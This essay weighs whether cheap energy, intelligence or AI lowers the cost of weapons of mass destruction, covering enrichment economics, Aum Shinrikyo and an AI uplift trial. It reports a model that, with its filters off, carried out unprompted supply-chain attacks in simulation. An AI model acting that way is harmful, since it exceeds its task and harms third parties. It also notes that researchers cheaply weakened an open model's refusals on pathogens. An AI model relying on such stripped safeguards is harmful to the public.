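The machines that make energy cheap could also be dangerous. In *What If Our Technology Turns Against Us?*, Cowen says it is a general principle of world history that people eventually turn new technologies into weapons or use them in war. His examples include the horse, the railway and nuclear power. If cheap electricity came from small reactors in thousands of towns, many more people would work near nuclear fuel and inspectors would have many more sites to check. If it came from solar panels at the same price, there would be no extra uranium or plutonium to guard. The peer who spoke before Russell in 1945 was thinking of atomic power when he linked energy to weapons, and his argument does not apply to other energy sources.

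Spacecraft are a better example for Cowen, because the source of their energy makes no difference. Anyone who can fly a ship at very high speed can also crash it into a city. A one-tonne object travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries 4.5 thousand trillion joules, or about 1.1 megatons of TNT. Its energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 10 per cent of the speed of light it would carry about a hundred times as much. Private citizens who owned such ships would have the equivalent of hydrogen bombs, even if their society tightly controlled uranium.

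Other writers have worried about abundant energy, though not always because of weapons. In his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that energy might be free within a few decades. He thought technology was becoming too powerful for a planet of fixed size, and he worried, among other things, that countries would use control of the climate as a weapon. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1975 that giving society cheap, abundant energy would be like giving a machine gun to "an idiot child".

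Ehrlich's machine gun comparison was about environmental damage. He expected people to use cheap energy to pave over and exploit the rest of the planet. This fear depends much more directly on the price of energy than Cowen's does, because people use more energy when it costs less. Ehrlich's fear is close to what Bostrom calls a Type-2b vulnerability, where many people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons. Ehrlich could be right even if no private person ever obtained a nuclear weapon.

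### What the energy in an explosion costs

In a simple test of Cowen's worry, Nielsen priced the energy in a nuclear explosion as if someone had bought it from a power company, at a rough wholesale price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A kiloton is about 1.16 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $58,000.

Nielsen estimates that a kiloton of energy, about what a small nuclear explosion releases, costs roughly $50,000. That is already about the price of the imagined bomb that Cowen fears.

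One kiloton would not destroy a large city. The Hiroshima bomb released 15 to 20 times as much energy, which would cost between $0.9 million and $1.2 million at the same price. Electricity would have to fall to about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour for that much energy to cost $50,000. But Nielsen puts the cost of the American bomb project at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, some 20,000 times the price of the energy. If energy had been the main obstacle, thousands of rich people could have afforded a bomb decades ago.

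Some modern weapons cost less than the same amount of energy bought as electricity. Nielsen cites an estimate from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, that each B83, an American hydrogen bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons, cost $4.9 million in 1996 dollars. The estimate includes research and testing but not the cost of keeping the bomb in service. He converts this to about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, which he finds astonishingly low. At that rate the bomb cost less than $10 million, while the same energy from a power company would cost about $70 million.

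This is possible because a bomb maker doesn't pay for the energy already stored in atomic nuclei. Similarly, an oil company pays to extract and refine oil, but not for the ancient sunlight that supplied its energy.

Ordinary nuclear power shows how large the gain can be. The World Nuclear Association says a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 140,000 units of enrichment work a year, and a centrifuge plant uses about 50 kilowatt-hours for each unit. Enriching a year's fuel therefore takes about 7 million kilowatt-hours. The reactor can generate up to 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours from that fuel, more than a thousand times as much. Even with gaseous diffusion, which takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit, the reactor would generate about 25 times the electricity used for enrichment.

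Nielsen's comparison suggests that a finished weapon can cost less than the same amount of energy bought as electricity. If so, the price of electricity can't set a minimum price for the weapon. The $50,000 figure for six kilotons is only a share of the B83's price, though. A buyer would need a whole bomb, at nearly $10 million, from a government that already had the factories and the staff.

### What a bomb maker pays for

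Most of the money in the American bomb project went on producing fissile material. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 Brookings history of American nuclear spending, attributes about 63 per cent of the total to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the main job was enriching uranium. Another 21 per cent went to Hanford in Washington state, which produced plutonium. Los Alamos, which designed and assembled the bombs, accounted for about 4 per cent.

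In *Doomsday on the Cheap*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) points out that the fissile material in the Hiroshima bomb cost well over $1 billion, whereas a lump of gold as heavy as the entire bomb would have cost $5 million to $6 million in 1945. Later programmes could avoid much of the wartime waste, but Wellerstein thinks that even a very economical one would need serious infrastructure. He regards the bomb as a weapon made by states and for states, though he allows that a few multinational corporations could probably build one if someone gave them free use of the technology.

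Electricity could still be important if it were most of the cost of running that infrastructure, as it once was. The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which reflect how much uranium a plant processes and how far it separates the isotopes. The World Nuclear Association gives the electricity use of both methods and the market price of an SWU for three different years. At Nielsen's 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity bill is as follows.

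| | Centrifuge | Gaseous diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | 50 kWh | 2,500 kWh |
| Cost of that electricity | $2.50 | $125 |
| Share of the 2010 price ($160) | 1.6% | 78% |
| Share of the March 2016 price ($60) | 4.2% | 208% |
| Share of the March 2022 price ($92) | 2.7% | 136% |
| Saving if electricity halved in price | $1.25 | $62.50 |

Halving the price of electricity in 2010 would have saved a diffusion plant 39 per cent of what a unit sold for. In the diffusion era, anyone watching energy prices was watching a very large part of the cost of enriched uranium. The same fall in 2022 would have saved a centrifuge plant 1.4 per cent. At the 2016 unit price, a diffusion plant would have spent more than twice its income on electricity, which helps explain why every plant now operating uses centrifuges.

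The World Nuclear Association still describes enrichment costs as "substantially related to electrical energy used". That describes diffusion well, but the association's own figures show that it describes centrifuges poorly.

The larger expense today is the plant. Urenco, a European enrichment company, says it has invested about $5 billion in its New Mexico plant, which Power Magazine reports can produce about 4.3 million SWU a year. That is about $1,160 per unit of annual capacity. Spread over 25 years without interest, it comes to $47 per SWU, nearly 19 times the electricity bill. Estimates for two other American plants were lower, at about $600 per unit of annual capacity in Idaho and $920 in Ohio, but the developers cancelled the first and halted the second before completing it.

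These are commercial plants that make reactor fuel under inspection, so their costs are only a rough guide to what a secret weapons programme would spend. A secret programme could be much smaller, but it would have to pay more for concealment and could not hire openly. Both differences would probably make electricity an even smaller part of the total cost.

Enrichment also takes considerable skill. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe it as one of the most technically challenging stages in producing nuclear fuel. Isotopes of the same element behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers need an ingenious physical method to separate them.

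Even free energy would reduce the cost of a product only by the share spent on energy. For centrifuge enrichment in 2022, the customer would still have paid 97.3 per cent of the price. The American bomb project cost $20 billion in 2023 dollars, which is 400,000 times Cowen's figure of $50,000. Free energy could by itself reduce the cost that far only if energy made up at least 99.99975 per cent of it, and energy's share is far lower in every nuclear programme.

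Someone who shares Cowen's worry could reply that this leaves out indirect energy, since steel, concrete and transport all take energy and would get cheaper too. But the world usually spends less than a tenth of its income on energy, so making it free would directly cut the price of an average product by roughly that share.

A better reply is that the calculation assumes people keep using the same methods. Over many decades, very cheap energy might lead them to develop new ones, as it did with aluminium. But the danger would then depend on a particular invention as well as on the energy price. Cheap electricity did not make every metal as affordable as aluminium, and it might not lead to an easy way to enrich uranium.

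### Cheaper power and lower power use

People can spend less on energy because its price has fallen or because they need less of it. The two have much the same effect on an enrichment plant's accounts. Moving from diffusion to centrifuges cut the electricity bill as much as a price drop from 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to a tenth of a cent would have.

Cheaper electricity and more efficient enrichment have very different effects on how easy a plant is to hide. If the New Mexico plant used diffusion, it would draw about 1,200 megawatts around the clock, more than a large nuclear reactor generates. With centrifuges it needs about 25 megawatts. Free electricity would not shrink the diffusion plant or its power lines, and the plant would still give off a huge amount of heat. There is much less to conceal at a small centrifuge plant. The World Nuclear Association says that centrifuges are also economical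 at a smaller scale and that operators can build a plant in stages.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear security researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in a 2014 article in *International Security* that many countries could develop simple centrifuges with their own engineers, so restrictions on exporting the technology would not reliably stop them. His argument concerns states, which can employ a team for years, and is little evidence of what an individual with $50,000 could do. But he identified a way the barrier to nuclear weapons fell without any change in the price of energy.

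Wellerstein thinks that nuclear weapons are fairly easy to regulate because governments can spot the factories that make them. He asks how much harder it would be if every university physics department could build a bomb. A new enrichment method that used very little power in an ordinary-looking building would bring the world closer to that situation even if electricity became more expensive, so someone watching only energy prices would miss the change.

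### Harm that takes little energy

The energy needed to do a given amount of harm varies enormously. If the Hiroshima bomb released 15 kilotons and killed roughly 100,000 people, it used about 600 million joules per death. A rifle bullet can kill someone with a few thousand. A gunman fails to kill a whole city because he runs out of time and ammunition, or because the police stop him, and cheaper energy would not solve any of these problems.

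Some attackers also use other people's energy. An arsonist brings a match and burns the fuel already in the building. Pathogens can use far more of other people's energy because they reproduce. In the discussion under his essay, Wellerstein cites the 1918 influenza, which infected about 500 million people and killed between 1 and 3 per cent of the world's population. Infected people's cells made nearly all of the virus, using energy from the food those people had eaten. Nobody released that virus on purpose, but someone who deliberately started a similar pandemic would need hardly any energy after the first infections.

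Malicious software also spreads by copying itself, and each copy runs on its victim's computer and electricity. The damage comes from gaining control of machines that were already powerful or important. Cowen warns in his own column that cyberattacks could shut down significant parts of the economy, and he includes bioweapons among the technologies he fears. Cheaper energy would make little difference to either.

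Handwritten minutes of a Kremlin meeting on biological weapons in July 1989 offer some evidence on how cost relates to energy across types of weapon. The journalist David Hoffman describes them in a comment on Wellerstein's essay. They list a cost of 2,000 for conventional weapons, 800 for nuclear, 60 for chemical and 1 for biological, apparently in dollars. They don't state what each sum would buy, though Wellerstein wondered if it was one death. The figures are too unclear to be good evidence about actual prices, but if they do compare the cost of equal harm, they don't follow energy at all. Conventional weapons are the most expensive on the list, even though ordinary bombs can match the damage of an atomic bomb with a small fraction of its energy.

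Biotechnology provides a clearer test, because its costs have changed so quickly. Wellerstein points out that the cost of reading a human-sized genome fell from around $10 million to about $10,000 in the four years from 2008. Automation and better machines brought the cost down, while energy did not become a thousand times cheaper. Reading a genome is harmless in itself, and Wellerstein says making a dangerous virus was still much harder than newspapers suggested. But if dangerous biology became equally cheap, people watching energy prices would probably get no warning.

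Cowen may agree with most of this. In *Michael Nielsen on Collaboration, Quantum Computing, and Civilization's Fragility* (Conversations with Tyler, 2024), he described his fundamental worry as "just that cost becomes low", and Nielsen replied that he was more concerned about biosafety and computer security. If Cowen's worry is about cost in general, cheap energy is one possible reason destruction might become cheap, and he could drop the claim about energy and still be worried.

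### Weapons that need all their energy supplied

The price of energy matters most when an attacker has to supply all of it. Nuclear fuel, forests and human bodies already contain energy that someone can misuse, but a fast spacecraft has to be given its kinetic energy. If its owner buys that energy, they must pay for at least as much as the ship carries. The one-tonne ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries 1.25 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost $62.5 million at 5 cents each even if the engine wasted nothing. If energy became 1,250 times cheaper, the same amount would cost $50,000.

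Antimatter is a similar case. Nielsen lists whether there is an easy way to make it among the questions he finds both horrifying and tempting as a scientist. Antimatter and ordinary matter destroy each other on contact and turn all their mass into energy, so half a gram of antimatter could release about as much energy as the Nagasaki bomb. There is no natural supply to mine. Making half a gram would take at least 25 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $1.25 million at 5 cents each, and real methods waste nearly all the energy they use. If a civilisation could make and store antimatter efficiently, the price of energy would be a sensible measure of the danger.

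Neither weapon is close to being built. The Parker Solar Probe, the fastest spacecraft yet, reached about 190 kilometres per second with the help of the Sun's gravity, while 1 per cent of the speed of light is about 3,000 kilometres per second. Cowen's estimate of 700 or 800 years leaves a lot of time for progress, but he told Patel in 2020 that he was not optimistic about space. He thought the difficulty of travel and the speed of light were binding constraints, and expected perhaps some holidays on the Moon. If he is right, people will probably never own the ships that would make cheap energy as dangerous as he fears.

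## The case that intelligence and knowledge are the danger

Patel argued to Cowen that if a nuclear bomb ever costs $50,000, intelligence will have made it that cheap. Cowen had defended AI on the ground that more intelligence is normally good, and that people it wouldn't help "have some really big problems anyway". Patel replied that if civilisation has only about 800 years left, the reason is presumably something that intelligence will produce. He doubted that intelligence is always good if a few centuries of it end in ruin, though he didn't want anyone to stop pursuing it for that reason.

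Cowen accepted that intelligence is a gamble and said he would take it. He said humans are doing better than the other great apes and have done incredible things, even though they face very large risks. He would like people to be more aware that they are gambling. He thinks it is too late to stop because the fundamental choice came hundreds of millions or even billions of years ago, when life became decentralised. Once many separate creatures compete, the more intelligent ones have an advantage, and nobody can reverse this for all of them.

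This is a good answer to someone who wants less intelligence in the world, which Patel did not ask for. It leaves open how fast to go and which sciences to be careful with. Cowen's comparison with the apes also relies on humanity's good record so far, which any species would have until its luck ran out.

Patel's point is too broad to help anyone decide what to watch, though it is hard to dispute. Intelligence produced the bomb, but also vaccines, fire engines and the methods inspectors use to account for uranium. Other writers have made the claim more specific, and they differ about whose intelligence matters and what it would do.

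### Dangers hidden in nature

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether anyone will ever find a recipe for ruin that a small group with typical education and resources could follow. He knows of none today, but he thinks people will probably discover one eventually if science continues under its present institutions. He also thinks artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would make that discovery happen sooner.

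He argues that nature contains dangerous possibilities that nobody suspects until they understand the relevant science, and that acting on them may then be easy. The clearest example is his imaginary planet covered in magnesium, whose inhabitants lack only the knowledge of chemistry needed to destroy it. On Earth, building a nuclear weapon takes more than knowledge, because uranium ore needs extensive processing to yield fissile material.

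Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also does not think that people can pursue only the safe part of science. His example is quantum mechanics, which made much of modern medicine, materials science and computing possible, but also helped physicists to build nuclear weapons. It is hard to see how anyone could have had the benefits without making the weapons possible too. The two are even closer in biology. Researchers who want to use viruses to deliver gene therapy have to learn what makes a virus spread, harm its host or escape the immune system, and an attacker would want to know the same things.

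Researchers sometimes discover a danger by accident. Nielsen mentions that in the 2000s scientists unintentionally produced a form of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. Biologists had also been working towards "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of normal ones, until many of them concluded that immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms. They published a warning and gave up the work. They too discovered the danger by learning more, but they did so before anyone had made the bacteria, when a fairly small group of specialists could still agree to stop.

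Nielsen admits that he relies on intuition in judging how likely it is that a recipe for ruin exists, and he thinks that people's intuitions depend on their training. Physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce fire and chain reactions, while economists mostly have not. He contrasts himself with Szilard and Einstein, who could give Roosevelt detailed claims about which materials would undergo fission and why. He also explains why it is hard to make a similar case that superintelligence is dangerous. If people can already describe a route to ruin, nobody needs superhuman intelligence to find it. A convincing argument would also lead people to prevent the disaster, and anyone sensible who knew a route would be reluctant to publish it.

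All this would explain why there is so little public evidence of recipes for ruin. But there would be equally little if none existed, so the explanation doesn't support the belief that they do. The remaining evidence is the historical pattern, which is suggestive. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen describes vulnerability as a spectrum. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not have threatened humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, by devoting a sizeable fraction of the world's resources to it. He thinks that bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. The first two points are well established, but the third is disputed, and the complaint on Hanson's blog that nobody has produced a data series showing such a trend applies to it.

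### Ability for people who already have the motive

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, jokes that the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He calls this Moore's Law of Mad Science, after the rule of thumb that computer chips double in power at regular intervals. He did not measure the rate, but the joke has a serious point, because a lower minimum would include many more people. About 1 person in 32,000 has an IQ above 160, and about 1 in 44 has an IQ above 130. If the minimum fell from 160 to 130, which would take 45 years at Yudkowsky's rate, the number of people clever enough would rise from about 250,000 to about 180 million.

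A slow, steady fall in the skill that an attack requires could therefore multiply the number of capable people by 700. On Bostrom's assumptions, halving the number of willing attackers barely changes the risk, but a 700-fold increase in capable people would change it a great deal.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more careful version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He describes powerful AI as a rite of passage that he believes humanity can survive. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. He grants that continued exponential progress is not certain. Gizmodo quotes a passage in which he imagines a "disturbed loner" who wants to kill people but lacks the discipline or skill. AI would raise this person to the level of a PhD virologist.

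Amodei worries that an AI adviser could give people who want to kill at random the abilities of a virologist without the temperament. Few people now have both the ability and the desire. Virologists with PhDs have spent years on patient work and have careers to lose, so very few of them want to kill at random, and people who do want to are seldom capable of such work.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect might be. Suppose that 100,000 people have the skill to commit mass murder, and that one person in a million would do it if they could, which is the share Bostrom thinks plausible for people whom no punishment deters. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If skilled people are ten times less likely than others to have the motive, it is 0.01. If AI gave the skill to all 8 billion people, the expected number would be 8,000.

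Nobody expects the jump to be that simple. AI companies train their models to refuse such requests, and someone with a virologist's knowledge may still lack a laboratory. But the refusals are a weaker barrier than they might seem. Nielsen reports that a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars adapting an openly available language model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. So the argument depends mainly on whether even a willing adviser can make a novice competent.

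### A century of research in ten years

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse are more concerned with the pace of research than with lone attackers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems do is growing more than 500 times faster than the amount humans do. AI still contributes a small part of the total. Once its contribution rivals that of humans, total effort would grow at roughly AI's rate, and they think the world would then make a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

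To convey what this would be like, they imagine events after 1925 happening ten times faster, while people still think and hold meetings at their ordinary speed. The United States would drop the bomb on Hiroshima about three months after launching the Manhattan Project, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum over Cuba.

They list several weapons that such a decade might produce. Cheaper gene synthesis could reduce the expertise and money it takes to engineer a pathogen. Factories could produce armies of insect-sized drones. Governments with a vastly larger industrial base could build far larger nuclear arsenals. "Atomically precise manufacturing", a hypothetical way of building objects molecule by molecule, could produce many of these weapons and others that nobody has thought of. They expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to be significantly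 higher for many years, although they add that the same research could produce protective technologies.

The pathogen clearly supports the fear of cheap private weapons, but a nuclear arsenal a hundred times larger than today's would belong to a government, and each warhead might still cost far more than any private buyer could pay.

Their argument also affects how to read Cowen's estimate of 700 or 800 years. If the danger comes from inventions, and inventions arrive ten times faster, 800 years' worth would take 80. But when Cowen first gave the estimate, he had in mind wars that have a small chance of breaking out each year. If those are the danger, faster research would not bring the end forward in the same proportion, though it could still raise the yearly chance of war, for example by giving a leading power a reason to strike before a rival overtakes it.

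### Intelligence, knowledge and practised skill

These writers use words like "intelligence" and "understanding" for at least three different things. General intelligence is the ability of a person or machine to solve new problems in many fields. Specific knowledge consists of facts, designs and instructions that someone can write down. It may cost billions to discover but almost nothing to copy. Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice that cannot be fully passed on in writing, such as how to perform surgery or ride a bicycle.

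The difference between general intelligence, specific knowledge and tacit knowledge matters because each becomes more available in a different way. Computers can increase the supply of general intelligence. A single leak can make specific knowledge available to everyone. Tacit knowledge normally spreads only as fast as people train one another, unless a machine can do the skilled work itself.

| Argument | What it mainly depends on | What else must be true |
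|---|---|---|
| Patel | General intelligence, used over centuries | Its discoveries make weapons cheap for private buyers as well as for states |
| Nielsen | General intelligence to find a recipe, then specific knowledge to follow it | The recipe needs little practice and no scarce material |
| Yudkowsky | Specific knowledge and tools that let less able people succeed | Lack of intelligence is what holds most attackers back |
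| Amodei | Tacit knowledge, which AI supplies or replaces | Advice can do the work of training |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | General intelligence in enormous quantities | Experiments and factories can keep up with the thinking |

Nielsen defines a recipe for ruin as easy to follow, which excludes any recipe that depends on tacit knowledge, because only a trained person could follow it. Evidence that today's weapons require practical skill therefore does not refute him, though it suggests that the known weapons are not recipes for ruin. The same evidence bears directly on Amodei's argument, because the loner he describes would have to do something that currently takes years of training.

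The assumption about experiments limits the last argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. Nielsen discusses the objection that even many superhumanly intelligent scientists might help surprisingly little, since science depends on facts that have to be observed. He thinks superintelligence would remove many current bottlenecks, for instance by using robots to gather data, but that new ones would then appear.

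### Designing a bomb on paper

In 1964 the American government began a fairly direct test of whether a lack of secret knowledge was keeping other countries from building a nuclear bomb. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next, or nth, country to get one. The nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, recruited young physicists with recent PhDs and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive using only unclassified information. Three took part in all, two at a time. When they wanted to know how a test would turn out, they described it and experienced staff calculated the result.

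They finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory judged their design credible. So a couple of capable beginners could work out for themselves what the wartime project had employed some of the world's best physicists to discover. It helped that they already knew a bomb was possible, and that they had better published physics and expert feedback that a terrorist group would not get.

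The experiment tested specific knowledge, with the physicists supplying the general intelligence. It hardly tested tacit knowledge, because nobody had to machine a part or handle plutonium, and it did not address how to obtain fissile material. Los Alamos accounted for so little of the wartime project's spending that getting a perfect design for free would have left nearly all of the cost.

Nielsen also reports that Ted Taylor, whom he calls the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a method so simple that he preferred to keep it to himself. Taylor's remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built them, and he suggests that this may be because fissile material is scarce.

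If design knowledge had been the barrier, private bombs should have begun to appear in the six decades since the Livermore physicists finished their design, but none is known to exist. This is strong evidence against watching intelligence alone in the nuclear case, even if every physics student today has access to a better tutor than those physicists had.

### What Aum Shinrikyo could not buy

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited some of the country's brightest graduates and received hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the American military academy at West Point. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the apocalypse. Despite these resources, the cult's best-known attack, the release of the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killed 13 people, and its biological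 weapons are not known to have killed anyone.

Much of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from a project led by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy. Its report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), is based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar who worked on the early stages of the project, summarised it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He says that apparently nobody had questioned these people in any detail about the biological programme before. The police had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people. The interviews therefore recorded events from more than fifteen years earlier, told by men who had reasons to slant their accounts, and some technical questions remain open.

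In 1990 the cult sprayed large volumes of what it believed to be a deadly toxin near American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but was otherwise unharmed. In 1993 the cult tried again with what it hoped was anthrax. Police took samples after neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody tested the samples until after the underground attack in 1995.

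Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous form of either organism. But he calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that even if the members had solved this problem, other problems would probably have stopped them. The head of the programme had done doctoral work on viruses but was not a microbiologist, and Bleek says he lacked tacit knowledge of how to work with bacteria. So even a highly trained scientist could be a novice at the work the programme required, because it belonged to a neighbouring field.

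Chemistry was easier for the cult. At the launch of the report, Danzig said that biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas appropriately trained people can make chemical weapons by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Even with chemical weapons, the cult had trouble killing people. Nielsen cites a historian's claim that police found enough sarin to kill over four million people, but that figure assumes every dose reaches somebody, and delivering the doses is a separate and difficult problem.

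Aum's failure is the best historical support for Amodei's argument. The cult had the motive, the money and several years, so competence was a large part of what it lacked, and Nielsen fears that AI will increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence". A brilliant AI adviser could have told the cult that its product was harmless, and perhaps why.

Some of the cult's difficulties had other causes. Its members avoided legitimate suppliers for fear of being traced. In 1990 the arrest of three leaders over a land deal convinced them that a police raid was coming, and they dismantled their weapons facilities. They also sent people to Serbia to look for Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines, and took an interest in space mirrors several miles across. Bleek describes short attention spans and little patience with technical problems within the cult, which would have limited how much good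 advice could help. Asahara himself blamed the failures on the Americans, who he said had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

Bleek concludes that biological attacks are harder than popular accounts suggest, but also that much of the cult's failure was due to bungling and that it kept trying after each setback. A more careful group might do better with fewer resources.

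### Novices in a laboratory

A randomised trial gives better evidence about AI advice than the case of any single cult. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks that together stand in for work with viruses. Some participants could use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, while the others had only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core series of tasks.

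Four of the 77 people in the group with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 in the group without it (6.6 per cent). Access to the models did not bring most novices close to competence in virology. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The study was too small to rule out that AI helped. So few people finished that one more success would have erased most of the difference between the groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 per cent, the researchers would have needed roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

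Small improvements can also compound when a project has many steps. If a novice has a 55 per cent chance of getting through each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five is about 5 per cent. If the chance at each step rises to 70 per cent, the chance of completing all five rises to about 17 per cent. These are not the trial's figures, but they show how a modest benefit at each step, which the trial could easily have missed, might triple the number of people who finish.

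The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of newer ones. The result is good evidence that tacit knowledge was still a serious barrier in the summer of 2025, but rather weak evidence about how much the best models of late 2026 would help. The participants were also beginners. Someone already trained in a related field, like the head of Aum's programme, might gain more from an adviser because he would know what to ask and could follow the advice.

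### Where the machine does the work itself

Software is different because an AI system doesn't need to teach anybody. It can write the code, run it, check immediately whether it worked and try again, so its user needs no skill. The system doesn't need a human hacker's tacit knowledge if it can get the same results.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's filters against cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs in a simulation. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and nobody had asked either model to attack those targets.

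This test examined how a model behaves on its own, so it doesn't measure how much a malicious beginner would gain from using one. The simulated target also had no staff watching for intruders, and the public does not get the model without its filters. But the test shows that the model itself had the necessary skill. The laboratory trial did not show this for biology, where a person still had to do the work by hand.

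A computer attack would also usually do far less harm than destroying a city. It could do comparable harm only if it disabled something like an electricity grid for a long time, which would depend as much on how the grid is built as on the attacker's skill. Software maintainers can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, so making skill easier to acquire does not automatically favour the attacker.

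### When skill is the obstacle

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, and intelligence helps with some steps much more than others. A group with an even chance of getting each of three skilled tasks right, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of obtaining the material it needs, would have a one-in-8,000 chance of success overall. A perfect adviser would make success at the skilled tasks certain and raise the overall chance to one in a thousand, so the group would still almost always fail. If the group instead had a 90 per cent chance of obtaining the material, the same adviser would raise its overall chance from 11 per cent to 90 per cent. The adviser makes success eight times more likely in both cases, but the group will probably succeed only if the material is easy to get.

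Nuclear weapons resemble the first case. Software resembles the second, since an attacker needs little more than a computer and a connection. Biology is probably somewhere between them and closer to software, because organisms reproduce, so an attacker doesn't need the equivalent of an enrichment plant. Aum's biological programme failed mostly because its members lacked skill. If AI or better laboratory tools supplied that skill, the remaining obstacles would be obtaining a dangerous organism, spreading it, and doing both unnoticed.

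Skill and material are not entirely separate obstacles. Fissile material is scarce partly because enriching uranium is so difficult, and an AI that was good at engineering could help with that. A state with poor engineers might gain a lot. But even with an AI's advice, a small group would need ore, specialised equipment and a building full of machinery that inspectors and intelligence agencies know how to look for.

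Nielsen would reply that someone might discover a route to a nuclear bomb that avoids enrichment. Nobody can rule this out, and a superintelligent physicist would be more likely than a human one to find such a route, if one exists. But the laws of physics determine whether it exists. No chemist can set fire to the ground, however skilled, and a superintelligent AI might likewise find that there is no easy way to make a nuclear bomb.

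## The case for watching the cost of destructive capability itself

An attacker has to pay for skill, fissile material, equipment, secrecy and a way to reach the target. Some people therefore think we should watch how much a given actor must spend to cause a given amount of harm, whatever makes that sum rise or fall, rather than watch energy or intelligence for its own sake. If millions of people could afford to destroy a city, it would make little difference whether cheap power, clever software or a careless arms dealer had brought the price down.

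In an online argument about genetically engineered babies, the economist Daniel Klein predicted that technological progress would "continue to lower the cost of destruction" (Econlib, 2015). He imagined a future in which anyone unhinged could flatten a city block with a device the size of a softball, and he saw a "vast asymmetry between production and destruction". The blogger he was arguing with had been defending progress, but agreed that this prospect was frightening. Klein's argument does not depend on what makes destruction cheaper, which he did not specify.

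In *Handling destructive technology* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers the objection that learning to control AI would only delay the inevitable. He agrees that the world would still need global coordination, because people may one day discover other simple technologies that destroy the world when used, and only a society that could reliably stop everyone from using them would be safe. He still thinks that controlling AI would be very valuable, partly because AI could make coordination easier.

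How much coordination people need depends on what the technology costs. Christiano has pointed out that if a dangerous technology requires a large industry, a government can guard the factories and look out for criminal groups of several hundred people, which police forces already do. If one person could make it at home, the government would have to watch everybody.

In the 2024 episode of Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked Nielsen how cheap a city-destroying nuclear weapon would have to be before he became very nervous. Cowen suggested that things might be fairly safe at $10 billion, but that at $50,000 "we're done for". Nielsen answered that both cost and expertise matter, though he was willing to assume that somebody with $50,000 could probably get the expertise too. He did not name a threshold, and he objected that nuclear weapons, though terrible, do not directly threaten civilisation.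 Cowen replied that enough of them would, and they agreed that the result might be like the fall of the Roman Empire. Cowen framed the danger in terms of the weapon's price and did not mention energy in this exchange.

### What the cost includes

The cost in question is the least that an actor A must spend or risk to cause a harm H with at least a chance p of success. In symbols:

C(A, H, p) = the smallest possible value of (materials + equipment + skill + delivery + concealment + expected punishment)

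The minimum is over all plans open to A that cause H with probability at least p. If A has no such plan at any price, the cost is infinite.

Money can buy most of these items. The cost of concealment includes the higher prices a group pays when it avoids legitimate suppliers, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Expected punishment is the chance of being caught multiplied by how bad the actor thinks being caught would be, expressed in money. Someone who intends to die in the attack puts this close to zero, so the same bomb costs them less than it costs a blackmailer.

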